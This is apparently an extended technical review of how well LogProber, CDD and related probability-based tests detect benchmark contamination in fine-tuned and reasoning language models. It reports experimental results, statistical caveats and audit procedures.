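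But Kocyigit (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that fine-tuning can also restore the score gain from contaminated training data. After 25 billion tokens of further pretraining, that gain was close to zero in some cases. It reappeared after supervised fine-tuning, and after a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, although neither stage used contaminated data. The two results may differ because further training can lower a model's score more when the model still remembers the test problems well. Normal accuracy in a base model therefore does not prove that the effect of contamination has disappeared, and Kocyigit recommends auditing models again after these later stages.

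### When a weak trace still raises scores

Light training can detectably change a model's probabilities without helping it to answer. In one GSM8K problem that Sela planted, a girl has 18 crayons, loses half of them and buys 20 more. After training on ten copies for three epochs with LoRA at rank 8, the model answered 42 instead of 29, then 38 on a second attempt. The fully fine-tuned model reproduced the published solution word for word. Perplexity still separated planted from held-back problems with an accuracy of 0.78 in the rank-8 condition. The crayon problem is only one example, and Sela did not report the models' benchmark scores.

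In multiple-choice tests, however, a small change in probability can change the answer. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.48 and a wrong one 0.52. If training raises the right option's log-probability by 0.1 nats relative to the wrong one's, the model switches to the right answer. The same improvement at every token of a 30-token question lowers the question's Safe Score only from 3.43 to 3.38.

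The 17-point gain in OLMo-7B came from just four copies. Many of the copied questions would probably have scored above LogProber's threshold, though nobody appears to have checked. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that detection can weaken after later reinforcement learning while benchmark scores stay inflated.

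The test may also miss questions the model saw during reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of making the training text more probable. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore describes signals based on text probability as ineffective for this stage.

An auditor who wants to know whether a score is inflated should measure accuracy directly as well as look for a trace. If the model was fine-tuned from a public base, the auditor can compare its gain in accuracy over the base on the suspect questions with its gain on new questions of similar content and difficulty. A larger gain on the suspect questions suggests that exposure raised the score, even if every Safe Score is above 1. Equal gains suggest that any exposure had little effect on the score, but they can also occur when a leak improved the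 model's general ability. Kocyigit found that after GRPO, contamination also raised scores on related benchmarks that had not leaked.

The comparison needs many questions. With 500 in each group and accuracies near 50%, the standard error of a simple difference in accuracy is about 3 percentage points. The auditor would easily notice a 17-point gain from training on the whole benchmark. If the model had trained on only a tenth of the questions, the average gain would be 1.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

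## Misses when only the answer was learned

A model can learn a benchmark's answers without learning to predict its questions. Its benchmark score then rises while the log-probability curve of each question stays steep, so LogProber can miss the leak even after heavy training on the answers.

### Leaving the question out of the loss

In pretraining, every token of a web page normally counts towards the loss, so a page with a question and its answer trains the model to predict both. Instruction tuning often works differently. It teaches a model to respond to users, who write the questions themselves, so many developers leave the question's tokens out of the loss. For a question Q and an answer with tokens a₁ to aₙ, the loss is then proportional to

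−[ln p(a₁ | Q) + ln p(a₂ | Q, a₁) + … + ln p(aₙ | Q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]

When the loss covers only the answer, the model still receives the question as input but isn't trained to predict its words. Its predictions of those words can still change, and even get worse, because training on the answer updates the same parameters. Standard Alpaca training computes the loss only on the responses. After Yax and colleagues trained Llama 7B on Alpaca alone, the rewritten puzzles had slightly higher Safe Scores than in the original model.

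Extending the curve to cover the answer would hardly help if the answer were short. Suppose each token of a 30-token question has 2 nats of surprise, and training raises the probability of a one-letter answer from 0.3 to 0.99. The Safe Score of the question and answer together then falls only from 3.44 to 3.40.

### Training on one part of a puzzle

Yax and colleagues tested both kinds of partial training on the seven rewritten puzzles, with the same number of copies and epochs as in their question-and-answer experiment. For answer-only training, they put the puzzle in Alpaca's instruction field, which doesn't count toward the loss, and the answer in the response field. For question-only training, they put the puzzle in the response field and left out the answer.

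| Training on the puzzles | Tokens that count towards the loss | Safe Score | Accuracy on the puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca only) | None of the puzzles' tokens | High | Moderate |
| Question and answer | Both parts | Low | High |
| Question only | The question | Low | No improvement |
| Answer only | The answer | Not low | High |

Training on answers alone produced the gain in accuracy that an auditor most wants to catch, and LogProber did not detect it. Seven puzzles are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the pattern is expected given the training loss, so it probably holds more widely.

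The question-only result matters for anyone who uses LogProber to correct a benchmark score. A web page may quote a question to discuss it, and some benchmarks publish their test questions but keep the answers private. A model trained on such text can get a low Safe Score on a question but still have to work out the answer. Marking every flagged question wrong would therefore deny the model credit for questions it had solved.

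### Planting answers in a small model

Shihab and colleagues also tested answer-only exposure in their Pythia-160M experiment. They planted the answers or their explanations as ordinary training text, whereas Yax and colleagues gave the model the question as input. The table shows how much planting lowered average surprise, in standard deviations of the clean model's scores, after subtracting the gap that already existed in the clean model.

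| Planted text | Number of items | Mean effect | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 200 | 1.01 | 0.90 to 1.07 |
| Paraphrase | 138 | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.84 |
| Shuffled words | 200 | 0.44 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| Answer only | 200 | −0.01 | −0.08 to 0.10 |

The answer-only effect was indistinguishable from zero in every run. If there is an effect too small for this experiment to find, it would be of little use to an auditor. An effect of 0.1, for example, would give an AUROC of about 0.53, and by the sample-size formula given earlier, an audit would need about 618 questions to detect a leak of the entire benchmark.

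The amount of planted text may explain part of the difference between the rows. Each item had four copies, but SQuAD answers are usually a few words long, so the answer-only runs probably trained on far fewer benchmark tokens. Only 138 of the 200 paraphrases passed the quality checks, which required the same answer, limited word overlap and agreement between two models that the meaning was unchanged. Shihab and colleagues therefore don't treat the order of the four effects as a causal comparison.

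The statistical test was also unreliable for answer-only exposure. In two of the five runs, it raised false alarms in 10% and 31% of trials with no exposed items, above the 7% limit Shihab and colleagues had set. So although average surprise showed no trace of exposure at this dose, the result doesn't rule out a small one.

### Question and response tokens in reasoning models

The same problem appears in larger models trained to reason step by step before answering. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 general reasoning examples plus half the questions from six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. A stronger model had written the responses, and the loss was computed only on these. The training data included three copies of each leaked question, so over five epochs the model trained on each one 15 times. Its average accuracy on the full benchmarks was 47.2%, compared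 with 38.4% for a model fine-tuned on the general examples alone.

An outside auditor has the questions but not the reasoning text used in training. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled eight responses to each question from the model and measured the probabilities it assigned to its own tokens. The next table compares AUROCs for question tokens, response tokens and both together, averaged over the six benchmarks. LiRA divides the model's average log-probability by that of a reference model trained on similar data.

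| Method | Question tokens | Question and response | Response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average surprise | 0.522 | 0.657 | 0.755 |
| Min-K% | 0.490 | 0.632 | 0.750 |
| LiRA | 0.475 | 0.779 | 0.891 |

The question tokens contained almost no usable evidence, and adding them to the response made detection worse. Wang and colleagues did not test the Safe Score. Their closest measure is probably Max-K%, which averages over the tokens with the highest probabilities, because the Safe Score also gives these tokens the most weight. On question tokens, Max-K% had an average AUROC of 0.587, but much of that came from one benchmark with only 15 leaked and 15 held-out problems. On the largest benchmark, with 674 problems, its AUROC was 0.494.

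Scoring the responses partly solves the problem, but it became less reliable after reinforcement learning on other problems. The AUROC of average surprise on response tokens fell from 0.755 to 0.613, and to 0.508 after longer training. LiRA's AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.801 and then to 0.718. The model had come to assign higher probabilities to its responses to both seen and unseen questions, so their log-probabilities overlapped more.

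The higher scores mostly persisted after the shorter round of reinforcement learning. The contaminated model then averaged 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that had gone through the same two stages without any benchmark questions. A detector's failure to find contamination at this stage is therefore poor evidence that a score is sound. Wang and colleagues ask developers to release more intermediate versions of their models, which would let auditors test for leaks after each stage.

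### CDD: comparing repeated answers

CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution) tests the answer by sampling it many times. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, introduced it for models that return only text. They reason that a model which has memorised an answer will keep producing nearly the same text, even when random sampling gives it the chance to vary. The method has four steps:

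1. Give the model the question and generate one answer by always taking the most probable token (the greedy answer).
2. Generate more answers by random sampling. Yax and colleagues used 50.
3. Count the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn each sampled answer into the greedy one. This count is the edit distance.
4. Compute the share of samples whose edit distance is at most α × l, where l is the length of the longest sample, capped at 100 tokens. Flag the question if this share is above ξ.

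Dong and colleagues set α to 0.05 and ξ to 0.01. For a 100-token answer, a sample therefore counts as a match if it is within five edits of the greedy answer. The method does not need the published answer, so it can also detect a model that memorised a different solution to the same question.

To test CDD, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned four models on HumanEval or GSM8K, varying the number of copies and the learning rate. On 2,224 test cases, CDD had an AUROC of 0.761 for code and 0.846 for mathematics, compared with 0.491 and 0.699 for the perplexity of the published answer. However, *No Memorization, No Detection* found that measures based on token probabilities were more sensitive than CDD in smaller models.

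CDD is very easy to trigger because a single match among 50 samples is a share of 0.02, which exceeds the threshold ξ of 0.01. If the model gives each token of a 100-token greedy answer a probability of 0.95, one sample has about a 0.6% chance of reproducing the whole answer, but the chance that at least one of 50 does is 26%. At 0.97 per token, that chance is 91%. Near-matches also count, so the true rates are higher. A small rise in confidence, whatever its cause, can therefore change CDD's result.

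### CDD and LogProber on the same questions

Yax and colleagues ran both methods on the models from their benchmark experiment, using these thresholds for CDD. The counts below for CDD's held-out questions were calculated from the published accuracy and precision, and are approximate for code.

| Benchmark | Learning rate | LogProber accuracy | LogProber flags (planted / held-out) | CDD accuracy | CDD flags (planted / held-out) |
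|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5e-4 | 1.00 | 100 / 0 | 0.50 | 100 / 100 |
| MMLU | 5e-5 | 0.98 | 95 / 0 | 0.50 | 100 / 100 |
| MMLU | 5e-6 | 0.57 | 13 / 0 | 0.50 | 100 / 100 |
| BigCodeBench | 5e-4 | 1.00 | 100 / 0 | 0.63 | 95 / 69 |
| BigCodeBench | 5e-5 | 0.99 | 99 / 0 | 0.68 | 93 / 57 |
| BigCodeBench | 5e-6 | 0.50 | 1 / 0 | 0.76 | 97 / 46 |

CDD flagged every MMLU question, planted or not, and did the same in the comparison model, which had trained on neither group. The test setup would have produced this result even with a model that knew nothing. Yax and colleagues cut each MMLU answer to one character, so a sample matched whenever it had the same letter as the greedy answer. A model that guessed evenly among four options would match a quarter of the time, and the chance of no match in 50 samples would be less than one in a million. The MMLU results therefore show that these settings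 don't suit one-letter answers. They provide little evidence for Yax and colleagues' explanation, which is that Qwen2.5 is confident because it is good at MMLU.

The coding half is a fairer test because the answers could be up to 100 tokens long. CDD's accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.76 as the learning rate fell, because false alarms dropped from 69 to 46 while recall stayed above 0.9. Higher learning rates may have caused more false alarms by making the model's code more uniform in general, including its answers to held-out problems.

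At the lowest rate, CDD clearly did better than LogProber on code, but its threshold is also much less strict. CDD needs only one near-match in 50 samples, whereas the Safe Score of a long question falls below 1 only after nearly all its surprise is gone. The result therefore doesn't show that the answers contained more evidence than the questions.

Yax and colleagues didn't run CDD on the models trained only on questions or only on answers, but they expect it to do much better than LogProber on both. That is plausible for answer-only training, but it contradicts their results for question-only training, where LogProber detected the puzzles and the model had not learned the answers that CDD would need to find.

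Some of CDD's apparent false alarms on MMLU could in principle be correct. Yax and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5 may have learned MMLU answers during its original instruction tuning, which LogProber would miss. They think it unlikely that the model was pretrained on the questions, because LogProber flagged none of the held-out ones, but that inference holds only if LogProber can detect an ordinary web leak.

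### Reading the two results together

Because LogProber tests the question and CDD tests the answer, Yax and colleagues suggest that combining the two results could narrow down what a model was trained on. The table gives their interpretation of each combination and adds other possible causes.

| LogProber | CDD | Reading by Yax and colleagues | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | Training on question and answer, or on the question alone with a confident answer | Predictable wording and a confident answer |
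| Flagged | Not flagged | Training on the question alone | Training on both parts that left the answers varied |
| Not flagged | Flagged | Answer-only training, or confidence | Light training on both parts |
| Not flagged | Not flagged | No contamination | Exposure that neither method can detect |

The mixed results are less informative than the table's third column suggests. In the coding run at the lowest learning rate, at least 96 of the 100 planted problems were flagged by CDD but not by LogProber. According to the table, this pattern suggests answer-only training or confidence, but the model had trained on both the question and the answer of every problem. The opposite pattern can also follow training on both. When Sela fully fine-tuned Pythia-410M on one copy of each GSM8K problem with its solution, the perplexity of the question perfectly separated planted from held-back problems,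 while CDD did no better than guessing.

If only CDD flags a question, the auditor still has to separate a learned answer from a confident one. With a public base model, the auditor can measure how much fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the correct answer A:

G = ln p(A | Q, fine-tuned) − ln p(A | Q, base)

If G is much larger for the suspect questions than for new ones of similar content and difficulty, that points to a leak, because general improvement should raise both. The gain can't exceed −ln p(A | Q, base), which is about 0.05 nats if the base model gave the answer a probability of 0.95, and 1.6 nats if it gave 0.2. Questions where the base model gave the answer a low probability are therefore the most useful. The auditor must select the new questions by the same rule, since questions with a low starting probability have more room to improve.

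This comparison works best when the answer directly follows the question. For models that reason first, *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) proposes the Zero-CoT Probe, which makes the model answer without reasoning and compares its accuracy on the original benchmark with its accuracy on altered questions that have the same structure. Losing the reasoning should hurt a model on both sets, but memorised answers would help only on the originals. In the paper's experiments, the probe detected direct and paraphrased leaks in models fine-tuned for the purpose and in models that earlier work had identified as contaminated. Its result applies to the benchmark as a whole and depends on the altered questions being as hard as the originals.

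### Two negative results

Yax and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat a question as clean when neither method flags it. How far two negatives should reassure an auditor depends on how often exposed and unexposed questions produce them:

odds of exposure afterwards = odds beforehand × P(two negatives | exposed) / P(two negatives | not exposed)

The coding run at the lowest learning rate supports the claim. CDD missed only 3 of the 100 planted problems, so at most 3 tested negative on both methods, compared with about 54 of the held-out problems. If a problem had a 50% chance of exposure beforehand, two negatives would lower it to about 5%. Nearly all of that drop comes from CDD, because LogProber flagged only one problem. The rule never applies on MMLU, because CDD flagged every question.

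Both methods can fail when training is lighter. Sela fine-tuned Pythia-410M on one copy of each planted HumanEval problem for three epochs, using LoRA at rank 8. CDD, perplexity and Min-K% each separated planted from held-back problems with an accuracy of 0.53. Sela chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy, and with only 32 problems in each group, this would produce an average of about 0.57 even for a method that carried no information. If someone initially put the chance of exposure at 50%, negative results from both methods would leave that estimate almost unchanged, even though the model had trained on every planted problem three times.

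Misses on reasoning models are more serious than misses after light exposure, which may not improve a model's answers. The reasoning models' exposure was not especially light, and the leak raised their average accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. Yet average surprise on question tokens had an AUROC of 0.522 and CDD had one of 0.558, both close to guessing, even though Wang and colleagues used a looser setting for CDD because it worked better. The training loss had left out the question, so surprise on its tokens revealed little, and the model's long responses varied too much for CDD even when it had learned from the leaked solutions.

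Two tests together also offer less protection than their separate recalls suggest, because the same weak exposure can make both fail. Suppose the model trained heavily on half of the exposed questions, where each test detects 95%, and lightly on the other half, where each detects 5%. Each test then has an overall recall of 0.5. If their misses were independent across all the exposed questions, both tests would miss 25% of them. Here both would miss about 45%, even if their misses were independent within each half.

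An auditor can measure this overlap by adding an answer-only group to the planting procedure described earlier. The loss would cover both the question and the answer in one group, and only the answer in the other, with several numbers of copies tested in each. The auditor can then compare the share of planted questions that both methods miss in each group with the share of held-out questions that test negative on both. This comparison shows how strongly two negatives indicate that a question was not in the training data, for that model and type of benchmark.
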